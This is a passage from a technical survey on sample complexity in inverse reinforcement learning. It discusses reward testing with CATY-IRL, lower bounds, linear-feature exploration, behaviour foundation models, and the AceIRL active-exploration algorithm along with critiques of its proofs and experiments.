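The number of exploration episodes depends on how many rewards the learner must be able to score. To score all rewards, it needs RF-Express. For a short list known beforehand, it can instead run a single-reward algorithm by Ménard and colleagues once for each candidate. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues stated the bound for short lists, H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε², only for a constant number of candidates. *Reward Compatibility*, also by Lazzati and colleagues, shows how the bound depends on the number of candidates, k.

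| Rewards to test | Exploration episodes | Expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| k candidates known beforehand | k · H³SA · log(k/δ)/ε² | H² · log(k/δ)/ε² |
| All rewards | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | H³SA · log(1/δ)/ε² |

Separate runs need fewer samples than one reward-free run when k·log(k/δ) is at most S + log(1/δ), ignoring constants. With δ = 0.01, that allows up to four candidates for 20 states and about a hundred for 1,000 states. For more candidates than that, CATY-IRL uses RF-Express.

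A longer list does not have to need this many episodes. Li and colleagues' method for a fixed list explores only once, for about H³SA/ε² episodes when ε is small enough. Its pessimistic planner does not supply J\*, but the learner can measure the value of the policy returned for each candidate by running it for about H²/ε² further episodes. Each extra candidate then needs HSA times fewer episodes than a separate run of the single-reward algorithm, or 2,000 times fewer with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. In 2025, Lazzati and colleagues proved that CATY-IRL is unimprovable, up to logarithmic factors, for the set of all rewards. Their proof does not support their broader claim that this holds for every list too long for separate runs.

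The bounds on the number of expert trajectories come from averaging total reward over demonstrations. For one candidate reward, each demonstration's total lies between −H and H, so about H²/ε² demonstrations are enough. To cover all rewards, Lazzati and colleagues use the fact that the error in Jᴱ is linear in the reward, so it is largest for some reward whose entries are each 1 or −1. There are 2^(SAH) such rewards, and covering all of them multiplies the number of demonstrations by about SAH.

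This is more than the learner needs if the expert is deterministic. The bound for plain counting is smaller, and Lazzati and colleagues note that the learner could also use the estimate from MB-TAIL. Without constants and logarithms, the bound in the table gives 80 million demonstrations for 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, compared with 800,000 for plain counting and 18,000 for MB-TAIL's estimate.

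CATY-IRL's exploration bound for all rewards is H times smaller than RLE's and does not require a tiny ε. CATY-IRL also solves an easier problem, since it only checks rewards it is given, while RLE constructs rewards. Lazzati and colleagues did not test CATY-IRL in experiments.

### Why demonstrations cannot reduce the worst case

Demonstrations alone cannot determine the score, however many there are. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove this with an expert who always takes the first of two actions, which leads to a state without reward. The expert's score is 0 if the untried second action leads to the same state, and 1 if it leads to a state with reward 1. The demonstrations are the same in both cases.

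The learner therefore has to explore, but it could use the demonstrations to decide where. CATY-IRL doesn't do this, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that in the worst case it loses almost nothing. Their proof uses an environment that starts in a waiting room:

1. The learner can leave the room at any of about H different steps. It then walks down a branching tree to one of about S end points and takes one of A actions there.
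2. Each action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The good state pays 1 per step, but only from a fixed step onwards, late enough that a learner loses nothing by staying in the waiting room as long as it can. The bad state pays nothing.
3. One combination of step, end point and action may secretly have a slightly better chance of reaching the good state. The improvement is of order ε/H, which raises J\* by 2ε.

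A learner that estimates J\* to within ε has to find out whether such a combination exists. Detecting an improvement of order ε/H takes about H²·log(1/δ)/ε² attempts, and there are about HSA combinations to check. Even for a single candidate reward, the learner therefore needs

Ω( H³SA · log(1/δ) / ε² )

episodes. The expert is no help, because at the first step it leaves the waiting room through a separate door, into a state where it stays for the rest of the episode. The bound holds even if the learner knows the expert's visitation distribution exactly.

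The expert earns nothing behind its door, so its score under this reward is very large, and a learner with a small threshold could reject the reward without exploring the tree. A small change to the construction prevents this. If the expert's state gives 0.5 whenever the good state gives 1, the expert earns exactly as much as the best policy without the secret combination. The score is then 0 if there is no such combination and 2ε if there is, so the learner has to search even when its threshold is small.

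For all rewards, Lazzati and colleagues replace the good and bad states with about S final states. Each combination reaches some of them slightly more often than others. As in Jin and colleagues' lower bound, the learner has to find out which ones, and this takes about S times as many attempts. Together, the two constructions give a lower bound of

Ω( (H³SA / ε²) · (S + log(1/δ)) )

episodes. RF-Express matches this up to logarithmic factors without using the demonstrations. For a learner that must score every reward, no exploration scheme, with or without demonstrations, can therefore improve on reward-free exploration in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

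The result applies to scoring rewards, not to imitation. An apprentice in the same environment needs one demonstration and no exploration, since it only has to follow the expert through the door. In the hard environments, the expert also never visits the states the learner needs to know about, and the learner must score all rewards at once. The proof does not show how much demonstrations help when the expert visits those states, or when only some rewards are plausible.

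### Experts who make mistakes

This score assumes that the expert is optimal. The 2025 paper also covers an expert whose shortfall under its true reward lies between two known limits, L and U. A candidate's score is then the distance from J\*(r) − Jᴱ(r) to the interval from L to U.

Suppose a driver is known to lose between 0.1 and 0.3 per episode. A reward under which he loses 0.35 has a score of 0.05. A reward under which he loses nothing has a score of 0.1, because it understates his loss by at least 0.1.

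Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bounds for imperfect experts as for optimal ones, whatever the limits are. CATY-IRL estimates J\* and Jᴱ as before, and an error in the difference between them changes that difference's distance from a fixed interval by at most the size of the error. The learner must know the limits, and if they are wrong, more data will not correct the scores.

### Objective-free exploration

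The same exploration data let a learner plan for any reward and test any reward against an expert. Lazzati and colleagues therefore defined a more general problem, objective-free exploration. The learner knows the class of tasks it may face but not which task it will get, and it must explore enough to later solve any task in the class to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the class that contains planning and reward testing, reward-free exploration is enough, and in tabular problems it is also worst-case optimal up to logarithmic factors.

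They suggest two more tasks that may belong to this class, but they do not prove it:

- In matching performance, the learner receives a reward and a target value, and looks for the policy whose value is closest to the target. A game designer might want an opponent that wins about half the time, for instance.
- In imitation from observations alone, the learner sees which states a demonstrator visits but not which actions it takes. For each reward that depends only on the state, it looks for a policy that earns as close as possible to what the demonstrator earns.

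For tabular problems, uniform policy evaluation is enough to show that reward-free exploration works for matching performance. Suppose that P̂ predicts every value to within ε/2, and the learner chooses the policy whose predicted value is closest to the target. Randomised policies can achieve any value between the worst and the best, so if the target lies in this range, some policy achieves it exactly and has a predicted value within ε/2 of it. The chosen policy's predicted value is at least as close, so its true value is within ε of the target. If the target lies outside this range, the same reasoning shows that the chosen policy's true value is within ε of the best or worst possible value, whichever is closer to the target.

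Imitation from observations, as Lazzati and colleagues define it, is a special case in which the demonstrator's state visits and the reward determine the target value. Reward-free exploration is therefore enough for this task too, if the learner knows those visits.

Matching performance requires this much exploration in the worst case, because a learner with an unreachably high target has to find the best policy for every reward. For imitation from observations, Lazzati and colleagues show that the lower bound applies if the learner sees the demonstrator's visits only after exploring. If it sees them beforehand, it might need fewer episodes, and no one has yet proved a matching lower bound for that case.

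## Does the two-stage method still work when there are too many states to count?

A robot that steers by camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. If every image is a separate state, a bound such as H³S²A/ε² is useless, because the learner would have to return to each state many times. The learner has to apply what it learns in one state to similar states, which requires an assumption about which states are similar.

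### Features in place of states

Theorists usually start with the linear Markov decision process. In this model, the learner receives a feature map φ, which describes each state and action by d numbers. Transitions and rewards are linear in these features:

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) · μₕᵢ(s′) and rₕ(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) · θₕᵢ,

where both sums run over the d features. The learner knows φ but not μ or θ. By convention, the vector φ(s, a) has length at most 1 and the vector θₕ has length at most √d.

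Suppose a boat can be in a million positions on a lake. For each position and sail setting, two features give the shares of shelter and open wind, which add up to 1. In full shelter, the boat's next position follows one distribution, μ₁, and in fully open wind it follows another, μ₂. Where the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, it follows the mixture 0.7μ₁ + 0.3μ₂. A sailor who works out both distributions from a few positions can predict where the boat will go from all the others.

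For any value function V, the average value of the next state is Σ φᵢ(s, a) · wᵢ, where wᵢ is the sum of μₕᵢ(s′) · V(s′) over all next states s′. To plan, the learner therefore has to estimate only the d weights wᵢ at each step, which it can do by ordinary regression. A tabular problem is the special case with a separate feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA.

The lake example also shows how restrictive the model is. The boat's next position depends on its current one only through the two shares, so a boat near the north shore and an equally sheltered one near the south shore have the same chance of reaching any given spot next. A robot that reliably moves one cell at a time through a grid of a million cells needs about a million features, because no smaller set of distributions can produce a million different destinations. Lazzati and colleagues, who use the model for reward learning,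 concede that its assumptions are too strong for many real applications.

### Exploring directions instead of cells in a table

In a table, the learner's uncertainty about an action depends on how often it has tried that action in that state. With features, it depends on how often the learner has tried anything with a similar feature vector. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, measure it by

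uₕ(s, a) = min{ β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H },

where φ stands for φ(s, a), and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the data from step h. The factor β is of order dH, up to logarithms. In a tabular problem, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1) after n visits, much like the bonus in RF-UCRL.

Suppose there are two features, and the learner has 99 observations, all with the feature vector (1, 0). The square root is then 0.1 for any state and action with this vector, even one the learner has never visited. It is 1 for the untested direction (0, 1) and about 0.8 for (0.6, 0.8), which points mostly in the untested direction.

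Before each episode, Wang and colleagues' algorithm sets the invented reward to u/H, computes an optimistic policy for it by regression, and follows that policy. After K episodes, it can plan for any linear reward, again by regression and with u added as a bonus. The proof has three steps:

1. An episode that meets a lot of uncertainty also reduces it. Averaged over the K episodes, the best achievable value under the invented rewards is therefore at most of order √(d³H⁴/K).
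2. More data can only shrink u, so the final invented reward is no higher than any earlier one. No policy can then meet a total uncertainty of more than about H√(d³H⁴/K).
3. For any linear reward, the planned value is at least the optimal value. It exceeds the true value of the planned policy by at most about the uncertainty that this policy meets.

The planned policy is therefore within ε of optimal once K is of order d³H⁶/ε², however many states there are. The planned value is also within ε of the best possible value, because it is at least that value and exceeds the planned policy's value by at most ε.

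Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced the main term to

Õ( dH⁵(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² ).

The RFLin algorithm explores for each step of the episode separately and sorts feature directions by how hard they are to reach. In round i, it handles directions that no policy reaches with probability above about 2⁻ⁱ, and it allows an uncertainty γᵢ proportional to 2ⁱε. A direction the learner can reach in only one episode out of a thousand can have a thousand times the uncertainty of one it can always reach, because both then add equally to the final error.

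Round i takes about 2ⁱd/γᵢ² episodes. With γᵢ² of order 4ⁱε²/(dH⁴), this is d²H⁴/(2ⁱε²), so each round needs half as many episodes as the one before. All the rounds together take about d²H⁴/ε² episodes, and repeating them for each of the H steps gives d²H⁵/ε². Exploring each step separately also keeps the value function for the next step independent of the transitions recorded at the current one. This allows a β of order H√d instead of Hd, which reduces the number of episodes by a factor of d.

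RFLin's full bound has an additional term of order d^(9/2)H⁶/ε. With 10 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the main term is 32 billion episodes and the additional term is 20 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues' bound is 6.4 trillion, so their older algorithm has the better guarantee at this accuracy. For a problem of this size, RFLin's bound is smaller only when ε is below about 0.03.

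### Is being ready for every reward still more expensive?

In tabular problems, preparing for all rewards takes about S times as many episodes as learning for a single reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that linear problems have no such gap, apart from factors of H. Even a learner who knows the reward from the start needs at least order d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case.

The proof starts from a problem with a single decision. The learner can choose any unit vector with d entries as its action. The action's chance of success is ½ plus its dot product with a hidden vector, whose entries are each about ε/√d or −ε/√d. To choose well, the learner has to find most of the hidden signs. Finding one sign takes about d/ε² trials aimed at that entry alone. An action aimed at several entries tests each of them more weakly, so finding all d signs takes about d²/ε² trials.

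This does not remove the extra factor of S from tabular problems. A tabular problem treated as linear has d² = S²A², which is larger than both the S²A needed for all rewards and the SA needed for one. Knowing the reward doesn't help in the linear worst case because some linear problems are this hard even when the reward is known.

The features also have to describe the transitions. Wang and colleagues considered a weaker assumption, under which only the optimal values are linear in the features. They built a tree with about 2ᴴ branches, one of which leads to a hidden room where one of two actions earns a prize. When the learner receives the reward after exploring, it can work out the way to the room but not the right action inside, so it has to guess if it never found the room. Finding the room takes on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. For deterministic environments like this one, a polynomial number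 is enough if the learner sees rewards while exploring or has a simulator.

Reward-free exploration does not require linearity. Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2023), in *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, apply their method to reward-free exploration with more general classes of functions. They measure the complexity of a class by its eluder dimension, roughly the number of observations that can still be surprising given the earlier ones.

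### Why the feasible reward set does not scale

Features make exploration manageable, but recovering all the rewards that explain an expert still takes at least on the order of S expert samples, where S is the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues proved that this holds even in a linear model with a deterministic expert whom the learner can question in any state.

Suppose a courier starts each episode at one of a million junctions, chosen at random, and makes a single choice, left or right. The only feature is 1 for left and 0 for right, so the reward is θ for going left and 0 for going right. If the courier always goes left, every θ ≥ 0 explains the choices. If the courier goes right at just one junction, that choice implies θ ≤ 0 and the others imply θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 explains them all.

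The two feasible sets are far apart, and the learner can distinguish them only by finding the exceptional junction. After it has asked about half a million junctions, there is still a one-half probability that it has missed the exception. The features let it generalise about transitions and rewards, but not about the courier's choices. In a tabular problem, the exception would affect only the rewards at that one junction, but here a single θ has to explain all the junctions.

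Lazzati and colleagues checked whether smoothness would help. Requiring nearby states to have similar features doesn't, because in the courier example the features are already identical at every junction. Requiring the features of the expert's chosen actions to vary smoothly helps, since the learner can then ask about a grid of states and infer the expert's actions in between. But this recovers the expert's whole policy only under an extra assumption, and the grid may have to be extremely fine if different actions have nearly identical features.

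The two-stage method still works if the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states the expert visits. By exploring with RFLin, the learner can then estimate the feasible set to within ε after about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes.

### Why testing rewards does scale

CATY-IRL avoids the problem because it scores a reward by how much the expert loses under it. With θ = 1, a courier who goes right at one junction in a million loses 1 in one episode out of a million, so the score is 0.000001 instead of 0. The learner can miss the exception and still estimate the score accurately.

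In a linear model, the algorithm has the same structure as in the tabular case. It explores with RFLin and uses the planned value for a candidate reward as its estimate of J\*. This is accurate enough because the optimistic planner overestimates the best value by at most ε. For the expert's value, the learner averages the feature vectors at each step of the demonstrations. If ψₕ is the true average at step h, then

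Jᴱ(r) = Σ θₕ · ψₕ,

where the sum runs over the steps. The learner therefore needs only H vectors of d numbers each, however many states the expert visits.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that H³d · log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories, together with the episodes RFLin needs, are enough to score every linear reward. A direct calculation gives a smaller number of trajectories. With m trajectories, the error in each average feature vector has length about 1/√m. Since θₕ has length at most √d, the error in Jᴱ is at most about H√(d/m), which falls below ε when m is of order H²d/ε². With 10 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this reduces the number needed from 8 million to 400,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

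A short list of candidate rewards saves little exploration here, because the d² in the lower bound already applies to a single known reward. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that reward testing cannot avoid the d² either, but they have not proved a lower bound for testing in linear models.

### Merging states for an apprentice

MB-TAIL imitates by matching the expert's visits, so it needs correct predictions for every policy, while the theorems for linear exploration guarantee only good planning. Xu and colleagues therefore use a different assumption, called state abstraction. Someone has already sorted the states into G groups, and any two states in a group must agree on three things at every step:

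- the reward for each action,
- the probability that each action leads to each group, and
- the expert's action.

For a car with a camera, a group might contain all images taken at the same position and speed, whatever the clouds look like. The learner replaces each image by its group and runs MB-TAIL on the groups. The number of groups G then replaces the number of states S in the bounds, so they don't grow with the number of possible images.

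| Task | Assumption | Expert data | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering all rewards | Linear model | At least order S samples | |
| Recovering all rewards | Linear model, known expert policy | None | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Testing all linear rewards | Linear model | H³d · log(1/δ)/ε² trajectories | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Imitation with MB-TAIL | Known grouping into G groups | H^(3/2)G/ε trajectories | H³G²A/ε² |

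The three conditions are demanding because the learner needs the grouping before it knows the transitions, the reward or the expert's policy. It can partly check two of the conditions later. If the expert brakes in one image and accelerates in another from the same group at the same step, the grouping is wrong. If exploration shows that braking works on dry roads but not on wet ones, images of dry and wet roads belong in separate groups. But the learner cannot check whether the rewards agree, because it never observes the reward.

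In the earlier example, a walker reaches an orchard or a thicket and then stays there with no further choices. Merging the two places satisfies the conditions on transitions and expert actions, but not the one on rewards if only the orchard gives a reward. This matters when episodes can start at several forks and the demonstrations miss one of them. If the places are separate states, the learner can see that the expert usually ends up in the orchard and choose the path that leads there from the missed fork. If they are merged, both paths lead to the same group, so the choice seems not to matter.

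The theorem also requires the members of each group to behave exactly alike. With real images, an engineer could usually hope only for members that behave almost alike, which the theorem does not cover.

### Agents trained before anyone demonstrates a task

Deep-learning researchers have built agents, called behaviour foundation models, that use the same two stages but learn the features with neural networks. The agents train on a fixed set of transitions collected without a task reward, and a user can later ask for a particular behaviour.

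Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, use a design called forward-backward representation. It is based on the successor measure, which gives the expected number of future visits to each state after a given first state and action, with later visits counting less. As with visitation distributions, multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding up gives a policy's value. The networks approximate the successor measure by

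visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data. F and B are vectors of d numbers, and z is a vector that selects one policy from a large family. Given a reward, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over the training states to obtain z. It then takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every reward that depends on the state.

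To imitate an expert, the agent only has to find z. Pirotta and colleagues tested several ways to find it on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, with one demonstration per task. The score in the table is the agent's total reward as a percentage of the expert's, averaged over tasks.

| Method | What it does with the demonstration | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Trains a new policy on the expert's actions | 30.9% | 3 h 14 min |
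| TD3-IL | Runs a full reinforcement learning routine | 70.0% | 7 h 3 min |
| Cloning with a pretrained model | Searches for the z that best reproduces the actions | 68.2% | 1 min |
| Averaging with a pretrained model | Averages B over the states the expert visits | 68.8% | under 5 s |

Both cloning methods try to reproduce the expert's actions, but the pretrained one considers only policies that are approximately optimal for some reward. This restriction more than doubled the score. Another method, which treats later states of the demonstration as goals, scored 76.6%, though Pirotta and colleagues note that it applies to fewer kinds of task. The times exclude pretraining, so the overall time saved depends on how many behaviours the agent later imitates.

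The fastest method does not match the expert's visits even in theory. In effect, it rewards each state in proportion to how much more often the state appears in the demonstration than in the training data, and looks for the best policy under that reward. Suppose an expert spends 60% of its time in the orchard and 40% in the thicket, and both are equally common in the training data. The orchard then has the higher reward, so an agent that can stay there will never visit the thicket. If the expert's true reward was in the thicket, the agent earns nothing. Pirotta and colleagues also tried matching the expert's average features, which is closer to what MB-TAIL does, but scored only 50.9%.

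Later models handle a wider range of tasks. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) reports a model that performs as well as standard agents trained offline on a single task with full access to its rewards. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues built a model that controls a humanoid body to track a motion, reach a goal or optimise a reward, and found it competitive with methods designed for each task.

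None of this comes with guarantees like those for the two-stage method, which rely on exploration that provably covers every direction that matters. Here, the data come from whatever exploration method someone ran. For example, *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that need no further learning for a new reward. Most of its models were trained on public data collected with random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The approximation by F and B also introduces error, and the optimality result does not bound how much reward the agent loses because of it.

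A change in the environment adds another source of error. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics (2025)* addresses it with a second network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, object that such methods need training data from many versions of the environment. They keep the pretrained model fixed and change only the search for z. Their simpler method, RBFM-Light, chooses the z that performs best against a hypothetical adversary, which can shift a limited share of the expert's visits to the states where the agent imitates the expert worst.

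In three simulated environments, Agrawal and colleagues found this method considerably more robust than ordinary cloning with a pretrained model. But the share of visits that the adversary may shift grows quickly with the planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.98, a change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities lets the adversary shift 49% of visits, so the agent may prepare for changes far worse than any that could occur. A second method, RBFM-Heavy, rules out shifts that no change in the dynamics could produce, but takes more computation. Both methods measure imitation errors only in states that the demonstrations contain, so they don't test what a robot will do if a slippery floor sends it somewhere the expert never went.

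## Does exploring with the expert's reward in mind take fewer samples?

Reward-free exploration makes no use of what the expert reveals. If an expert at the fork always recommends the meadow path, a learner preparing for every reward still walks the cliff path. A learner that consults the expert as it explores might skip places that no longer matter. Lindner and colleagues built the algorithm AceIRL (active exploration for inverse reinforcement learning) on this idea. The learner follows one exploration policy for a batch of N episodes, recording the transitions and the expert's action in every state it visits. Then it chooses a new policy for the next batch.

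### The greedy version

AceIRL has a greedy version and a full version. Both start from a bound on how wrong the inferred reward could be. With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is

Cₕ(s, a) = (H − h) · min{ 1, 2√(2ℓ/n) },

where n counts how often the learner has taken a in s at step h, and ℓ is the logarithm of 24SAHn²/δ. The greedy version adds up these uncertainties over the rest of the episode:

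Eₕ(s, a) = min{ H − h, Cₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · max Eₕ₊₁(s′, b) },

where the maximum is over the next action b. This is the recursion of RF-UCRL with a different logarithmic factor. The learner follows it in the same way, but stops when the largest E at the starting state is at most ε/4. It needs a quarter of ε because the proof replaces the true transitions with P̂ twice and the true reward with the inferred one twice, and each replacement can cost as much as E.

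Lindner and colleagues describe the greedy version and RF-UCRL as essentially analogous. E depends on the visit counts and P̂ but not on the expert's answers, so the greedy version is reward-free exploration that also records those answers.

### The full version

Unlike the greedy version, the full version considers only policies that could still be optimal and plans for the uncertainty that will remain after the next batch.

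To narrow down the policies, the learner runs any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on its data and obtains one reward r̂ that fits the expert. It then keeps the set Π of policies whose value under r̂, as predicted by P̂, is within 10εₖ of the best. Here εₖ is the largest total uncertainty that any policy from the previous set would meet in an episode. It starts at H/10, so at first every policy is in the set. The error recursion becomes

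Êₕ(s, a) = min{ H − h, Cₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · max over π in Π of Σ π(b | s′) · Êₕ₊₁(s′, b) }.

The second change matters because the exploration policy stays fixed for a whole batch. Suppose a walker has taken the cliff path 10 times and the meadow path 12 times, and the next batch has 50 episodes. The greedy version sends all 50 down the cliff path, for totals of 60 and 12. The meadow path is then the less certain one, with an uncertainty proportional to 1/√12, or about 0.29. Splitting the batch so that each path reached 36 visits would have lowered both values to about 0.17.

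To plan such a split, the learner predicts how often an exploration policy π would visit each state and action during the batch, and adds those visits to the count:

Ĉₕ(s, a | π) = (H − h) · min{ 1, 2√(2ℓ / (n + N · d̂ₕ(s, a | π))) },

where d̂ is the visitation distribution in P̂. It then solves

min over π of max over π′ in Π of Σ d̂ₕ(s, a | π′) · Ĉₕ(s, a | π).

It selects the exploration policy that will leave the least uncertainty about the most uncertain plausible policy. The inner maximum is a linear program over visit probabilities. Replacing it with its dual, a minimisation, turns the whole expression into a single convex problem that standard software can solve. The learner has to solve this problem again before every batch, which Lindner and colleagues list as a practical limitation.

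Unlike the greedy version, the full version depends heavily on which reward the inference algorithm returns. If it returned the zero reward, every policy would be optimal and Π would never shrink. If it returns the original reward at the fork, the meadow policy earns 0.55 and the cliff policy 0.2, so the cliff policy drops out of Π once εₖ falls below 0.035. From then on, the learner has no reason to measure the cliff path more accurately, although that path's success rate determines how valuable the treasure could be without making the expert's advice wrong.

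The proof does not account for this because it assumes that every feasible reward is close to every reward in the estimated set. That cannot be true, since the zero reward and many others are feasible, and the differences between them do not shrink as the learner collects more data. The error bound holds only for two rewards built from the same V and g. The full version therefore prepares the learner well for one reward that explains the expert's behavior, but not for all such rewards.

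### What the bound promises

Lindner and colleagues state the sample complexity of the full version as the smaller of two terms. Counting single transitions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

min{ H⁵SA / ε², H⁴SA · ε_last² / (g_min² · ε²) }.

The left-hand term also holds for the greedy version and equals the paper's bound for uniform sampling with a generative model. In the other term, g_min is the smallest shortfall g of any action under the true feasible reward closest to r̂. The quantity ε_last is the value of εₖ one batch before the algorithm stops.

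The gap-dependent term reflects the idea that a bad action doesn't need an accurate estimate. A policy's total loss is the sum of the shortfalls of its actions, weighted by how often it takes them. If the uncertainty about every action is at most a small fraction of its shortfall, a policy's total uncertainty is at most that fraction of its loss. Policies in Π have small losses, so their total uncertainty is even smaller.

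This term is the smaller one when g_min exceeds ε_last/√H. With 20 steps and ε_last = 0.2, every wrong action would have to be worse than the best one by at least 0.045. If the batches are so large that ε_last is still 2, the threshold rises to 0.45, and the bound is more likely to be H⁵SA/ε². The bound is also H⁵SA/ε² whenever some state has two actions that are almost equally good.

The theorem does not establish this saving. The minimum is over all actions, including the best action in each state, which has a shortfall of zero. The gap-dependent term is therefore infinite, and only the worst-case term remains. Leaving out the best actions would make the term finite, but the resulting bound would be false for AceIRL's stopping rule. The learner visits one state per step, so after K episodes no count n exceeds K, and the total uncertainty along any policy in Π is at least about H²√(2ℓ/K).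 Getting this below ε/4 takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, or H⁵/ε² transitions, however bad the other actions are. Using the expert to direct exploration could still reduce the factor SA, but showing by how much would take a different theorem.

The worst-case term also needs a correction. Zhao and colleagues point out that the proof lacks a uniform convergence argument. The bound C covers only a value function V chosen before seeing the data, while the feasible rewards come from all possible functions V. As in reward-free exploration, covering them all takes about S times as many samples. Zhao and colleagues therefore restate the bound, in episodes, as

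H⁴S²A/ε² + H²SA/(Δε),

where Δ is again the probability of the expert's rarest action, and its term applies only if the expert names its actions.

With 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, the correction raises the main term from 100 million episodes to 2 billion. The corrected term is the same as the main term of RLE, the two-stage method for recovering all rewards, and the rate of RF-UCRL. So in the worst case, the known guarantees give AceIRL no advantage over exploring without the expert.

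### An error measure that can miss a wrong model

Zhao and colleagues also object to how AceIRL measures success. For each true feasible reward, Lindner and colleagues look for a recovered reward that leads to a good policy. The learner plans for the recovered reward in its own model P̂, and they score the resulting policy in the true environment under the true reward. They also apply the test in reverse, so every recovered reward must have a true counterpart. Under this measure, a wrong model and a reward computed from it can cancel each other out.

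Zhao and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every action leads to state 1, while the learner believes that every action leads to state 2. Suppose there are two steps, starting in state 1, with no shortfalls, and V is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The formula r = V − PV′ gives a true reward of 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 2, for a total of 1. With the learner's model, it gives 1 at both steps, for a total of 2. The totals differ by 1 in the true environment, so the distance in Zhao and colleagues' measure is at least 1. The distance in AceIRL's measure is 0, because every policy is optimal under both rewards.

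The same thing happens in every environment if the learner knows the expert's policy. AceIRL's distance is then 0, however wrong the transition model is, because for given V and g the optimal policies are those that use only actions without a shortfall, whatever the transitions are.

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. A learner that will only act in the same environment, using the same P̂, loses nothing, but it could have skipped the reward and followed the expert's answers. Anyone who wants to interpret the reward, plan with a better model or use it in a changed environment needs the reward itself to be right, which AceIRL's measure does not guarantee. Zhao and colleagues show that their measure is stricter, and that RLE achieves a small error in both measures with the same number of episodes.

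### How AceIRL did in experiments

Lindner and colleagues compared both versions of AceIRL with uniformly random exploration by counting the samples each method needed to bring its normalised regret below 0.4. This is a lenient target, since normalised regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They averaged over 50 random seeds and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to choose the reward.

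The main test, Four Paths, has 41 states, with one at the centre and ten along each of four paths. The goal is at the end of one path. Each direction has its own probability of failure, up to 0.3, and a failed move takes the learner the opposite way. Another test, Double Chain, is the 31-state chain on which Kaufmann and colleagues tested RF-UCRL. Episodes in both tests last 20 steps.

| Problem | Episodes per batch | Full AceIRL | Greedy AceIRL | Random exploration |
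|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 10,780 | 24,180 | 17,840 |
| Four Paths | 100 | 14,080 | 32,760 | 17,840 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 16,160 | 52,000 | 17,840 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 11,580 | 16,240 | 23,640 |
| Double Chain | 100 | 15,440 | 22,200 | 23,640 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 20,400 | 37,200 | 23,640 |
| Random environments | 1 | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| Chain | 1 | 142 | 153 | 161 |
| Gridworld | 1 | 48 | 46 | 45 |

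With batches of 50 on Four Paths, the full version needed 10,780 samples, or about 540 episodes, which is 40% fewer than random exploration and 55% fewer than the greedy version. With batches of 200, its lead over random exploration on Four Paths was smaller than the standard error of either figure. The greedy version did worse than random exploration on Four Paths at every batch size, presumably because it keeps following a policy for the rest of the batch after the reason for choosing it no longer applies. On the small problems, with 6 to 9 states, the three methods were about equal. A learner with a generative model needed only about 1,900 samples on Four Paths and 1,980 on Double Chain with uniform sampling.

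These results are weaker evidence than they seem that using the expert helps. The full version differs from the greedy one in two ways. It plans for the next batch and considers only plausible policies, and only the second change uses the expert. Planning for the next batch would help any explorer that works in batches. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant called Ace-RF, which plans ahead in the same way but explores without an expert. On Double Chain, it did significantly better than RF-UCRL when the batches were large. With batches of a single episode, where planning ahead matters least, the full version had no clear lead, although those problems may have been too small to show one. No experiment tested the restriction to plausible policies alone.

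The experiments have the same weakness as AceIRL's error measure: they score a policy that the learner planned in its own model. An apprentice that copied the expert's recorded answers would have been a useful comparison.

### Inferring an expert's constraints

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar pair of strategies for inferring which constraints an expert obeys when the reward is known. If a driver takes a long route although a shorter one would earn more, something on the shorter route must be forbidden. Many sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, so the learner recovers a feasible set, as in reward inference. The error in this set again depends on how well the learner has estimated the transitions and the expert's policy.

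Their first algorithm, BEAR, explores to reduce a bound on the total error, much like greedy AceIRL. The second, PCSE, chooses its exploration policy from a set guaranteed to contain the optimal policy. PCSE significantly outperformed the other exploration strategies in their experiments. This supports narrowing down the policies, but a learner that knows the reward can rule out policies more reliably than AceIRL, which relies on one estimated reward among many.

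### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

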